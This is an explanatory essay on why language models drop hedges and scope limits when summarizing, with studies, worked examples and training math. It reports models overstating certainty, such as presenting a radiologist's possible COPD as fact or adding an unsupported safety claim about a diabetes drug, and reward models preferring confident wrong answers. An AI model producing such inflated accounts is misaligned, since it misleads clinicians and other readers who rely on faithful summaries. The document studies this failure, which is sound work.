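# Why language models drop caveats: compression limits or a trained preference for assertive answers

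## What does it mean for a caveat to be lost, and what could cause it?

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarize, simplify and paraphrase documents. The new version often sounds more certain than the original. For example, "may reduce" becomes "reduces", or a result about one group of patients becomes a result about patients in general. Researchers have proposed several causes but haven't agreed on one.

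A radiologist reading a chest X-ray from a Boston hospital noted extra empty space behind the breastbone and listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways, as one possible explanation. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked Qwen3 8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to paraphrase the passage. The model presented COPD as the explanation. A clinician who saw only the paraphrase might begin treating a disease that the radiologist had listed as a possibility.

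A caveat is any wording that limits a claim by stating how certain it is, whom it covers, or what evidence supports it. A hedge is a caveat about certainty, such as "may", "suggests" or "cannot exclude". A scope limit is a caveat about coverage, such as "in this sample" or "in adults over 60". Linguists make finer distinctions. In *Aligning Uncertainty*, Kolagar and Zarcone (2024) distinguish epistemic wording ("It may be raining") from doxastic wording, which reports somebody's belief ("He believes that the Earth is flat"), and both from conditions ("If it rains, we'll stay in"). The first two work as hedges. Deleting "He believes that", for example, turns a report of someone's belief into a claim that the Earth is flat. A condition is closer to a scope limit because it specifies when the claim holds.

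### How a rewrite loses a caveat

The simplest way to lose a caveat is to delete it. In another pair that Belem and colleagues collected, the happiness of having a child "may be strongest" when parents first experience it, according to the source. A small Gemini model from Google paraphrased this as "is strongest".

A rewrite can also replace a hedge with a stronger verb. When asked to rewrite a finding for *The New York Times*, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 changed "These studies provide evidence that" to "Scientists have discovered that". The Gemini model similarly changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves" in a sentence that was already fairly confident. The Gemini sentence was one word longer than its source, so a lack of space didn't force the change.

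Scope limits are lost differently, and a reader can miss their absence more easily because the new sentence need not sound boastful. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives the example of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The trial's concluding sentence said that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and that it had no effect on body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Its summary left out the dose, the comparison with placebo, the 26 weeks and the null result on body mass index. It also added a claim about safety that the trial's concluding sentence had not made.

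Peters and Chin-Yee look for this kind of widening in the grammar. A claim about a specific or counted set of people can become a generic one, with no "many" or "75%" before the noun. A past-tense result, which refers to the people in the study, can shift to the present tense and seem to apply to everyone now. A description can also become a recommendation.

A summary can add a hedge while dropping scope limits. One abstract in the same collection reported that patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis had more blood clots within 90 days than patients who took enoxaparin. LLaMA's summary added "the study suggests" but left out both the osteoarthritis and the 90 days. Human writers do this too. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a paper that linked fathers' conversations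 about weight to dieting among adolescents. The popular version said that such talk between parents and kids "could" cause eating disorders, which is less certain but also broader and causal. Wührl and colleagues therefore rate certainty and generality separately. A researcher who counted only hedging words would score both rewrites as more careful than their sources.

### Sounding sure, being right and being calibrated

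Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds, whether or not the claim is true. Belem and colleagues treat it as a quantity *c* between 0 and 1 and define the change as

δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(source).

A positive δ is certainty inflation, where a rewrite expresses more certainty than its source, and a negative δ is certainty deflation. In the X-ray case, δ is positive even if the patient turns out to have COPD. The paraphrase would then be true but still unfaithful, because the radiologist had not claimed that much.

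Calibration, also a separate matter, is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of a large batch of answers given with 70% confidence should be correct. But the confidence in the X-ray report was the radiologist's. A model could keep or drop another writer's "possibly" whether or not it is well calibrated on its own answers, so evidence that chatbots answer questions with too much confidence bears only indirectly on lost caveats.

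The direction of the errors also matters. If a model overstated claims as often as it understated them, random error in paraphrasing might be enough to explain the mistakes. The explanations that follow are meant to account for a tendency to overstate.

### How developers train a language model

Language models start as base models, which are trained only to predict text in a very large collection of human writing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues the text with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, and then fragments of what looks like an online encyclopedia.

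Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. It starts with instruction tuning, in which developers collect requests paired with good responses and train the model to respond the same way, still by predicting one word at a time. Preference training then pushes the model toward outputs that people rate higher. In the classic form, people compare answers and choose the better one, and developers use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores any text with a single number. The first model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs of better and worse answers.

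Lambert explains that instruction tuning adjusts the model word by word, while preference training works on the whole response. Preference training could therefore reduce caveats even if no rater dislikes words like "may". If raters pick the cleaner-looking of two answers slightly more often than chance, and that answer tends to contain fewer hedges, many thousands of comparisons could be enough to gradually remove them.

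Training recipes in 2026 have more stages than this. Most now include reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where the reward doesn't have to depend on anyone's taste in prose. Several developers also train a set of specialist models and then train one final model to imitate them. Models were learning from other models' outputs before these specialist recipes existed. For example, other models, including GPT-4o, wrote most of the roughly one million instruction examples used to train the open model Tülu 3. GPT-4o had already been through preference training, so a preference for assertive prose could pass from one company's raters into another developer's model during instruction tuning, before the second model was trained with a reward model.

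Researchers disagree about how much post-training changes a model. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes an influential view that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mostly teaches format and style. Lambert thinks this view badly underrates what post-training now does for reasoning, but agrees that preference training in particular is largely about style. Since hedging is partly a matter of style, preference training is a possible cause of lost caveats.

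### Three explanations

The compression explanation is that models drop caveats because a length budget, the number of words an output may use, forces them to omit something, and omitting a caveat does little damage to the rest of the sentence. Without "possibly", the X-ray sentence is still grammatical and still about COPD, but without "COPD" it is useless. This explanation depends on a shortage of space, so it is false if caveats disappear just as often when the rewrite may be as long as the source.

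According to the preference explanation, models drop caveats because preference training, a part of post-training, rewarded unhedged prose. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may mark down answers that are hedged, or precise but complicated, and that models then learn to prioritize confident fluency. Much of the argument comes from *Relying on the Unreliable*, in which Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared models from different stages of training and also examined reward models and raters' choices. The preference explanation is false if a base model drops as many caveats as its post-trained version on the same rewriting task.

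The convention explanation is that models may also drop caveats because they copy genres of human writing that leave them out. Belem and colleagues note that science journalism tends to strip hedges from findings, whereas radiologists have standard phrases for degrees of doubt and academic authors consider hedging polite. A model trained on all these genres might follow the conventions of whichever one it associates with the task, however the source was written. This explanation would be false if models lost caveats equally in every genre, or if they lost far more than people writing in the genre the models supposedly copy.

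All three causes could each explain part of the loss, and they may reinforce one another. Headline writers have little space, so they drop "may", and readers get used to headlines without it. Some of those readers become raters, and a reward model learns from their choices. Preference training might also work by selection. The base model may already be able to write like a tabloid or a medical journal, and later training would make one of those styles the default. In that case, raters' choices would determine which human convention the model follows. Belem and colleagues propose convention and post-training as compatible hypotheses and leave the mechanism open. Experiments might be able to measure how much of the loss disappears when one cause is removed.

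### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each of the three explanations predicts for five observations if the other two are false. Brackets mark cells where two explanations make the same prediction.

| Observation | Compression alone | Preference alone | Convention alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting at equal length | Caveats survive | Caveats still vanish (same as convention) | Caveats still vanish, in genres that omit them (same as preference) |
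| An explicit instruction to keep caveats | Caveats survive; other content goes, or the text grows (same as convention) | Some caveats still vanish | Caveats survive, since the request calls for another way of writing (same as compression) |
| Human summarizers under the same length pressure | People lose about as many as models (same as convention) | People lose fewer than models | People lose about as many when writing in the same genre (same as compression) |
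| Base against post-trained models | Little difference at the same length (same as convention) | Post-trained models lose more | Little difference in the same genre (same as compression) |
| Repeated rewriting | Inflation levels off (same as convention) once the text stops shrinking | Certainty climbs with each pass until few hedges remain | Inflation levels off (same as compression) at the genre's usual certainty; blunter sources gain hedges |

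The compression and convention explanations predict roughly the same result in four of the five rows. Equal-length rewriting is the main test that separates them. Repeated rewriting also helps somewhat, because only convention would explain why an overconfident source comes out milder. The comparison of base and post-trained models most clearly distinguishes the preference explanation from the other two.

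None of the five tests cleanly separates the two explanations. Equal length does not quite remove the pressure on space, since a model can use its words on "Scientists have discovered that" and have none left for the sample size. The instruction to keep caveats is probably the weakest test, because preference training also rewards doing what the user asks, so a preference-trained model that kept every caveat on request would still be consistent with the preference explanation. The comparison with human summarizers is confounded by genre, because a specialist summarizing a trial for other doctors is doing a different job from a chatbot summarizing it for no particular audience, even with the same word limit.

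Base models are hard to test because they do not reliably follow instructions. An experimenter has to put a few sample rewrites before the text and let the model continue the pattern. If the samples keep their hedges, the output will tend to keep them too, so the result will reflect the samples rather than the model's own tendency. Comparing two companies' models is even less reliable, since the models differ in far more than post-training. Laubrock notes that some developers have released a version of their model from every stage of training. Researchers can use these versions to hold the base model fixed and look for the stage at which hedges start to disappear.

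## Why would shortening a text remove its qualifiers first?

Anyone who writes a summary has to decide which parts of the source to leave out. The compression explanation treats this decision as an optimization problem. Given a source text *t* and a length budget of *B* words, the summarizer chooses the summary *s* that solves

minimize *L*(*s*, *t*) subject to length(*s*) ≤ *B*.

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how much of the source's value the summary fails to convey. By this measure, a caveat can be omitted with little harm if cutting it adds little to *L*. A language model doesn't calculate *L* explicitly, but researchers can roughly infer what *L* would have to be from what the model keeps and drops.

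### Rate and distortion

The mathematics comes from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that covers lossy compression, which discards some of the original, as JPEG does with images. The rate is the size of the compressed version, and the distortion is the loss. For each level of distortion *D*, the rate-distortion function *R*(*D*) gives the smallest rate that can achieve it. *R*(*D*) falls as *D* rises, since a writer who accepts more distortion can use fewer words.

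Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, adapt the theory to summaries. They define the rate as the length of the summary divided by the length of the source, and prove that a summarizer with average distortion *D* can't have a rate below

*R*(*D*) = min *I*(*S*; *T* | length of *T*) / (average length of *T*).

The minimum is over all summarizing methods whose average distortion is at most *D*. The mutual information *I* measures how much a summary *S* reveals about which text *T* it came from.

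Their toy example has four equally likely texts of four letters each, a list of permitted summaries, and a table that assigns a loss to every pairing of summary and text. The lowest possible average loss is 0.75 with one-letter summaries, 0.25 with summaries of up to two letters, and zero with up to three. A different loss table would give different numbers and could change which summaries are best.

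In ordinary compression, a decoder rebuilds the original from the compressed file, so only the file's size matters. But the reader of a summary reads the compressed version itself, and nothing restores a "may" that was dropped. Arda and Yener point out that the wording of a summary therefore matters as well as its length.

The theory doesn't specify how to measure loss, and researchers have chosen different measures. Arda and Yener use the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers a language model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. "The drug reduces pain" and "The drug may reduce pain" probably have similar embeddings, so dropping "may" would add little loss on this measure. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) uses the percentage of questions about the source that a summary leaves unanswered. On that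 measure, dropping "may" adds no loss unless one of the questions is about how certain the finding is. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) scores fidelity against a hierarchy of the source's content, but lets users define distortion differently.

### A nine-word budget

Suppose the source says, "The drug may reduce pain in adults over 60 in a trial of 48 people." The core claim, "The drug reduces pain", takes four of the 15 words. The hedge "may" adds one, the scope limit "in adults over 60" adds four, and "in a trial of 48 people" adds six.

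One way to measure what a summary loses is to take off a point for each topic it leaves out (the effect on pain, the age of the patients or the size of the trial). A second measure also takes off a point if the summary sounds more certain than the source.

| Summary | Words | Loss: topics only | Loss: topics and certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug reduces pain | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| The drug may reduce pain | 5 | 2 | 2 |
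| The drug reduces pain in adults over 60 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| The drug may reduce pain in adults over 60 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| The drug reduces pain in a trial of 48 people | 10 | over budget | over budget |

If the measure counts certainty, the best summary within the nine-word budget is "The drug may reduce pain in adults over 60". If it counts only topics, the versions with and without "may" both have a loss of 1, so even a slight preference for brevity removes "may", although the budget has room for it.

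The trial size, by contrast, can't fit beside the core claim under either measure with this wording, so the length limit does force that caveat out. An editor could still include it by writing "The drug may reduce pain (48 adults over 60)", which is also nine words. A length limit means that something has to be cut, but the loss measure determines what. Cutting a one-word hedge barely shortens the text, whereas a caveat that needs its own clause can be too long to fit.

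The same point holds if each word carries a penalty instead of the text having a fixed limit. Suppose the summarizer minimizes the loss plus λ times the number of words. It then keeps a phrase of *n* words if omitting it would add more than λ*n* to the loss. When every omission adds one point to the loss, raising λ removes the trial size first, at λ = 1/6, then the age limit at 1/4, and "may" only at 1. So if all caveats mattered equally, short hedges would be the last to go. For "may" to go first, its weight in the loss would have to be less than a sixth of the trial size's. Replacing "suggests" with "shows" saves no space, because both are one word.

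Word limits are also looser in practice than in this example. Retkowski and Waibel (2025), in *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for 50-word summaries of video transcripts. With an ordinary prompt, the summaries missed the target by 6.4 words on average. Starting the model's reply with a restatement of the instruction reduced the average miss to 3.5 words. With misses this large, the model could add "may" to several sentences without making its summaries noticeably worse at meeting the limit.

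### What models keep at 10 words and at 200

Researchers can estimate a model's loss measure by lowering the word limit on its summaries and checking what it leaves out. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes et al., 2025) did this with 13 models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. The models summarized 200 abstracts of randomized medical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language technology, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. Each summary had a limit of 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 words.

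Trienes and colleagues tracked the content with a list of questions for each genre, such as what condition a trial treated. One model answered each question from the original document and split the answer into small claims. Another model checked how many of those claims the summary supported. If very short summaries still answered a question, the summarizing model was treating that information as important.

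For the medical trials, the focus of the study and the condition it treated scored consistently higher than other topics, even in 10-word summaries. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. This fits the compression explanation, since the models included these details when they had more room. Each model also ranked the questions in almost the same order across five runs, so the omissions weren't mostly random.

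Trienes and colleagues scored how fully summaries kept different kinds of information, on a scale from 1 to 5. Two questions about a study's limitations scored 1.1 and 1.6, while a question about the implications or recommendations of a medical trial scored 4.6. The trial abstracts averaged only 290 words, so a 200-word summary of one still had room for a sentence of qualification.

The three physicians who rated the questions for the medical trials disagreed with the models' priorities. They all gave statistical results the top rating of 5, compared with 2.5 for the summaries. They rated implications 2.0, partly because they thought readers should draw their own. But experts didn't rate limitations highly either, at 2.3 and 2.6 for the two questions. Experts might also write summaries that don't match their ratings.

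The study doesn't count hedges separately, and its scoring could easily miss their removal. It counts a claim as kept if the summary supports it. A summary that states "The drug reduces pain" supports the source claim "The drug may reduce pain", because anything that happens is also possible, so the overstated version could receive full credit. The results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about caveats that take a sentence, such as limitations, but very little about words like "may".

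### Counting the hedges that survive

Kolagar and Zarcone counted the uncertainty expressions in articles and in their summaries. They took 150 articles of 600 to 700 words from *Education Week* and a blog about habits, and had GPT-4 summarize each in at most 200 words. GPT-4 also labelled the expressions in both versions, and two linguists corrected its labels on a sample.

The articles contained 1,425 labelled uncertainty expressions, and GPT-4's summaries kept 44% as many (632). But the average summary was only 23% as long as the average article, at 154 words compared with 654. Uncertainty expressions therefore rose from about 1.5 to 2.7 per hundred words. If GPT-4 had cut qualifiers first, that rate should have fallen.

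Those totals can't show whether the right claims kept their hedges. A summary that drops a whole sentence also drops its hedge, but this misleads nobody. Certainty inflation occurs only when the summary keeps a claim and drops its hedge. Kolagar and Zarcone came closer to measuring this by pairing each labelled passage in a summary with the most similar passage in the article and checking whether both contained the same type of expression.

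| Type of expression | In articles | In summaries | Share of labels in the paired article passages that the summaries matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic ("It may be raining") | 795 | 356 | 50% |
| Doxastic ("He believes that…") | 197 | 89 | 50% |
| Investigation ("We examined…") | 221 | 97 | 59% |
| Dynamic ("I have to go") | 163 | 55 | 32% |
| Condition ("If it rains…") | 49 | 35 | 33% |
| All | 1,425 | 632 | 49% |

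Only about half of the expressions in the article passages had a match in the paired summaries, and about a third of the expressions in the summaries had no match of the same type in the article passage. GPT-4 may have moved hedges between claims, added new ones or changed their type. Labelling errors could also account for much of the mismatch, since about 80% of the labels were correct when the linguists checked two further articles. The types also include expressions such as "I have to go", which express no doubt about whether anything is true.

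The summaries also averaged about 46 words under the limit. Each had roughly five fewer uncertainty expressions than its article, and many such expressions are a single word, so GPT-4 had room to keep more of them.

Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, shortened the transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos. When the small model Qwen2 7B wrote summaries, conversational hedges such as "maybe" and "kind of" fell from about 46 to 9 per thousand words. Formal hedges such as "in some cases" became more common, so part of the change was a shift from spoken to written style. Tentative words became rarer, but so did words that express certainty, so the summaries weren't simply more assertive.

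Wake and colleagues also had a model extract medical sentences and the text around them without rewording them. This also shortened the transcripts, but it didn't significantly change the frequency of words expressing tentativeness or certainty. The comparison is loose because the two methods may have removed different amounts of text, but it suggests that much of the change came from rewriting rather than shortening.

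### Caveats that need a clause

A real shortage of space should matter most for longer caveats. *KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 compression systems on cases that included 1,364 in which a fact held only under a stated condition. In one case, a region had 45,000 species of wildlife "according to Investigator Sel Varo's survey last century", and other surveys had found other numbers. The invented names prevented models from filling gaps from memory.

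The general-purpose models had instructions to keep such qualifiers, and the standard budget allowed about twice the text needed for the essential facts. Google's Gemma 4 31B kept the condition in 85% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 84%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept it in only 50% and the smallest Llama model in 14%. The models had the same sentence budget, so such a wide gap suggests that they select content differently.

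Man and colleagues then varied the sentence limit from half the standard number to double. The three strongest language models improved by 33 percentage points on average at keeping every necessary fact, while the three weakest improved by 4. So the limit was making the strong models drop facts, much as the compression explanation predicts. The weak models apparently gained little from the extra room because they didn't recognize what they needed to keep. These gains cover all the facts the benchmark's questions required, and conditions were only one kind.

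A limit on the number of sentences also puts little pressure on a model to cut single words, because it can lengthen a sentence to add "may" without exceeding the limit. Retkowski and Waibel found that Llama 3 used an average of 50 words in a one-sentence summary, but only 22 words per sentence when it could write eight sentences.

Longer summaries reduce other kinds of distortion but don't eliminate them. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) didn't measure hedges, but it tested how summary length affects decisions. GPT-5.4-mini compressed each of 150 financial documents into 5 to 40 bullet points, and a second model made decisions from the results. With longer summaries, the second model's probabilities moved closer to those it gave after reading the full document, but its top choice still changed more often than random variation would explain.

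Very dense shorthand can also lose small qualifiers because its notation has no way to express them. *Telegraph English* (2026) describes a method that rewrites text in compact symbols. The method's errors cluster around dates, units and conditions. In one legal document, a deadline of 30 calendar days became "30D" because the notation could not distinguish calendar days from business days.

### Tightening the limit and counting hedges

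Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, varied the length limit and scored the hedges that survived. They studied handoffs, in which one AI agent summarizes a conversation for another that can't see the original. Their 36 invented conversations contained 72 phrases that limited how the next agent should treat a fact, including 14 hedges such as "probably" or "not confirmed".

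Another model scored each phrase 1 if the summary preserved it, 0 if it was absent, and somewhere in between if it was paraphrased or weakened. With looser formats, hedges averaged 0.94 for GPT-5-mini and 0.84 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open reasoning model. With a limit of one sentence and 25 words, those averages fell to 0.48 and 0.38. The facts needed for the next agent's task stayed at 0.97 or above.

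Hedges vanished as the limit tightened, which seems to support the compression explanation, but the models cut far more than the limit required. The original conversations averaged 29 words, so a 25-word limit required a cut of about 14%. GPT-5-mini cut the text by 45% and DeepSeek by 64%, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process. The one-sentence rule may have contributed to the extra cutting. DeepSeek also cut 38% under a 40-word limit, although the average conversation was already shorter than that. The models seem to have treated the limit as a request to be brief, which is closer to a penalty on every word than to a fixed maximum length.

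The types of phrase that survived the 25-word limit are also hard to explain by length.

| Type of phrase | Example | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on disclosure | "do not include in the final report" | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Limit on audience | "for the coordinator only" | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Hedge | "probably" | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Claim of ownership | "Alex told me this privately" | 0.29 | 0.08 |

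If the models had given these phrases equal priority, a word like "probably" should have survived more often than a seven-word ban on disclosure, because it takes less space. Instead, the hedges survived much less often, as did the ownership claims, which often tell the reader where information came from. With only 14 hedges and 10 ownership claims, the exact figures are imprecise, but the gaps are large and run in the same direction for both models.

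One possible reason is that models treat bans and audience limits as instructions, and hedges as commentary that the next agent can do without. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this idea by changing the label on the limiting phrases from "context" to "instructions" while keeping their wording the same. Average survival changed by no more than about 0.07 in either direction, with no consistent gain. The researchers therefore don't claim that models drop these phrases because they treat them as background.

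## Does preference training reward unhedged prose?

In the handoff experiment, models gave hedges a low priority even though most are short. If the preference explanation is right, models learned that priority from human raters' choices.

### From paired choices to a score

Developers fit the reward model, *R*, to raters' choices between two responses to the same request *x*. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of a rater choosing response A over response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

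P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*(*x*, A) − *R*(*x*, B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Developers minimize the loss −log P(chosen over rejected), averaged over all the pairs (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*). Minimizing it raises the score of whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones. The formula doesn't include why a rater made a choice, so hedges can lower a score even if the raters only cared about clear writing.

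When developers then train the language model, they maximize

average of *R*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the model during training, and π₀ is the starting model, which has usually been through instruction tuning already. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the probabilities in π have moved from those in π₀, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible π is

π\*(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*R*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

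where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π\* into the objective, which becomes β log *Z*(*x*) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π\*, so that is the maximum.

Training therefore multiplies the probability of each response by exp(*R*/β) and rescales. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) point out that errors in the reward model matter most where this exponential weight is large. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model but is designed to reach the same optimum.

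### How a small tilt grows

Suppose two responses are identical except that one contains a hedge. Dividing one probability by the other gives

odds of plain over hedged after training = odds before × exp((*R*(plain) − *R*(hedged))/β).

Suppose also that raters pick the plain version 53% of the time. A reward model that fits those choices exactly will score the plain version higher by ln(53/47), or about 0.12. If the starting model wrote each version half the time, the optimum depends on β as follows.

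| β | Odds of the plain version multiply by | Share of responses that still hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 8% |
| 0.01 | about 165,000 | almost none |

When β is 1, the trained model hedges as often as raters choose the hedged version. When β is smaller, the model exaggerates the raters' preference. Small values are used in practice. Leng and colleagues set β to 0.05 for Mistral 7B and 0.01 for Llama 3 8B.

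Real training stops well short of the optimum, though. Those runs made a single pass over 20,480 prompts. Real answers also differ in many ways, and a helpful hedged answer can easily outscore a poor unhedged one. The table shows how a three-point tilt could grow, but it isn't a forecast.

### Hedges before and after preference training

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues looked for a bias toward unhedged prose at several stages of training. They ran their tests in 2023, so the results don't describe current chatbots. They classify hedges as "weakeners" and expressions such as "I'm 100% certain" as "strengtheners", while a plain statement contains neither.

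The team gave 284 multiple-choice questions to three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Davinci was a base model, text-davinci-002 had been instruction-tuned, and text-davinci-003 had also been through preference training. Forty of the 49 prompts asked the model to express how certain it was. The first two models used more weakeners than strengtheners, and text-davinci-003 did the reverse.

Meta's LLaMA-2 models showed the same reversal between the base and chat versions. But the chat versions had received both instruction tuning and preference training, so only the GPT-3 comparison points to preference training specifically. Zhou and colleagues also raised the sampling randomness to its maximum, and strengtheners still outnumbered weakeners. This makes it less likely that the trained models were just choosing their most probable wording more often.

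They then examined an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project by pairing questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" with the opening of a reply and recording the model's score for each pair. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw similar openings and decided whether to rely on the assistant's answer or look it up.

| Opening of the reply | Average reward score | How often people relied on it |
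|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
| Weakener | −1.86 | 10% |

The gap between plain statements and weakeners is 5.89. If β were 2, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of a plain statement over a weakener by exp(5.89/2), or about 19. A model that initially wrote each equally often would then write the plain statement 95% of the time.

That value of β is only an illustration, because reward scales are arbitrary. If a developer doubles every score and also doubles β, the optimum doesn't change. With a β of 0.05, the same gap would multiply the odds by more than 10⁵¹. This implausibly large number mainly shows that a score from one reward model means little in another team's training setup.

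The scores also overstate how strongly raters preferred plain statements. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 means a rater would choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time. But in the human choices used to train this reward model, Zhou and colleagues found that texts with weakeners won only 9% less often than plain texts. One likely reason is that the scored replies were openings with no city after them, such as "I think it's". Raters probably saw few fragments like that, so the reward model was scoring text unlike its training data.

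The raters' choices are better evidence. The reward model was trained on four datasets, which included answers to web questions, summaries and conversations with an assistant. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so about 47% of the texts with a weakener were chosen. The table on β above uses this split.

Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts than in preferred ones (2.95% against 2.72%), so the bias against hedges didn't come with a preference for strengtheners. Plain statements received reward scores 5.89 points higher than statements with weakeners and 3.21 points higher than statements with strengtheners. More than half of the apparent penalty for doubt could therefore be a penalty for any comment on certainty before the answer.

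The preference-trained models probably used so many strengtheners partly because of the prompts. Most prompts asked for a statement of certainty, so a plain answer was a poor response. That left strengtheners and hedges, and strengtheners scored 2.68 points higher. When the prompt simply asked the question, at most 5% of answers contained either kind of marker.

A trained bias against hedges would explain why "may reduce" becomes "reduces". It is a much weaker explanation for why a Gemini model changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves", since the source was already unhedged and the rewrite added emphasis. A model that had learned the conventions of science journalism might make that change without any influence from raters.

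People relied on answers with plain openings almost as often as on answers with strengtheners, so deleting a hedge is enough to make a claim sound certain and can mislead readers.

### Complete answers and newer reward models

Zhou's team tested a single reward model on unfinished replies. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on complete answers. One was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou's team had used, and another led RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models, at the time of the study. The questions came from four tests of knowledge and reasoning. Each answer appeared in a direct form ("The answer is…") and a hedged form ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…").

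By the researchers' standard, a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer. All five reward models reversed the last two, significantly favouring direct wrong answers over hedged ones. Adding a hedge to the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

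A reward model of this kind can therefore push a language model toward confident wrong answers over hesitant correct ones. The result also answers the main objection to the earlier scores, since these replies were complete. But the hedge was unusually heavy. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" expresses personal doubt and delays the answer by several words, whereas the "may" in a medical abstract does neither.

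Length is a possible confound because hedges add words. Fein and colleagues compared concise correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, with wordier correct versions averaging 477. The older OpenAssistant model scored the wordy versions higher. Several newer models scored the concise versions higher, and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a wordy correct one, possibly because their developers had tried to remove an earlier bias toward long answers. But the OpenAssistant model also penalized hedges, even though it rewarded extra words, so length can't fully explain the penalty.

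For the newer models, the preference and compression explanations may overlap. If a reward model scores shorter answers higher, training can teach the language model to write briefly even without a length limit. That could produce the excess cutting in the handoff experiment. Hedges would then disappear partly because raters or reward models score hedged answers lower and partly because hedges add length.

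Leng and colleagues tested stated confidence by attaching different numbers, such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2", to identical copies of responses from an earlier version of RewardBench. Reward models tended to give the copy with the higher number a higher score, even when human judges had rejected the response. Removing an instruction that asked for a confidence rating weakened the bias but didn't eliminate it.

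The same team compared models before and after preference training, with instruction tuning already complete in both cases. On a test of commonsense questions, the models gave a fairly wide range of confidence ratings before preference training, but afterward the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. This comparison isolates preference training better than the LLaMA-2 one, and it covers both reward-model training and DPO. Leng and colleagues then developed a remedy that retrains the reward model. However, they measured a number that the model attached to its own answer, and a model could easily learn to write "Confidence: 10" while still using the word "may" in its prose.

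### What raters fail to notice

Raters might also be worse at catching mistakes in assertive text. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), using hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively. The tasks included summarizing news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, another marked specific errors, and a third judged how assertive each text was. The researchers also checked a sample carefully to estimate the true error rates.

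When the text was assertive, the crowdworkers missed more factual errors, and they missed many even when it wasn't. They also missed more of what Hosking and colleagues call inconsistency in assertive text, where a response misrepresents information in the request. If the request contains an article to summarize, changing its "may" to "does" would be an inconsistency. A rater has to compare the summary with the article to catch this, which takes more effort than judging whether the summary reads well.

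In an earlier part of the study, inconsistency also counted for much less in quality ratings than a refusal to answer. Raters who missed the lost hedge would not penalize the summary, and those who noticed it might penalize it only slightly. An assertive summary could therefore win even if no rater preferred assertive prose.

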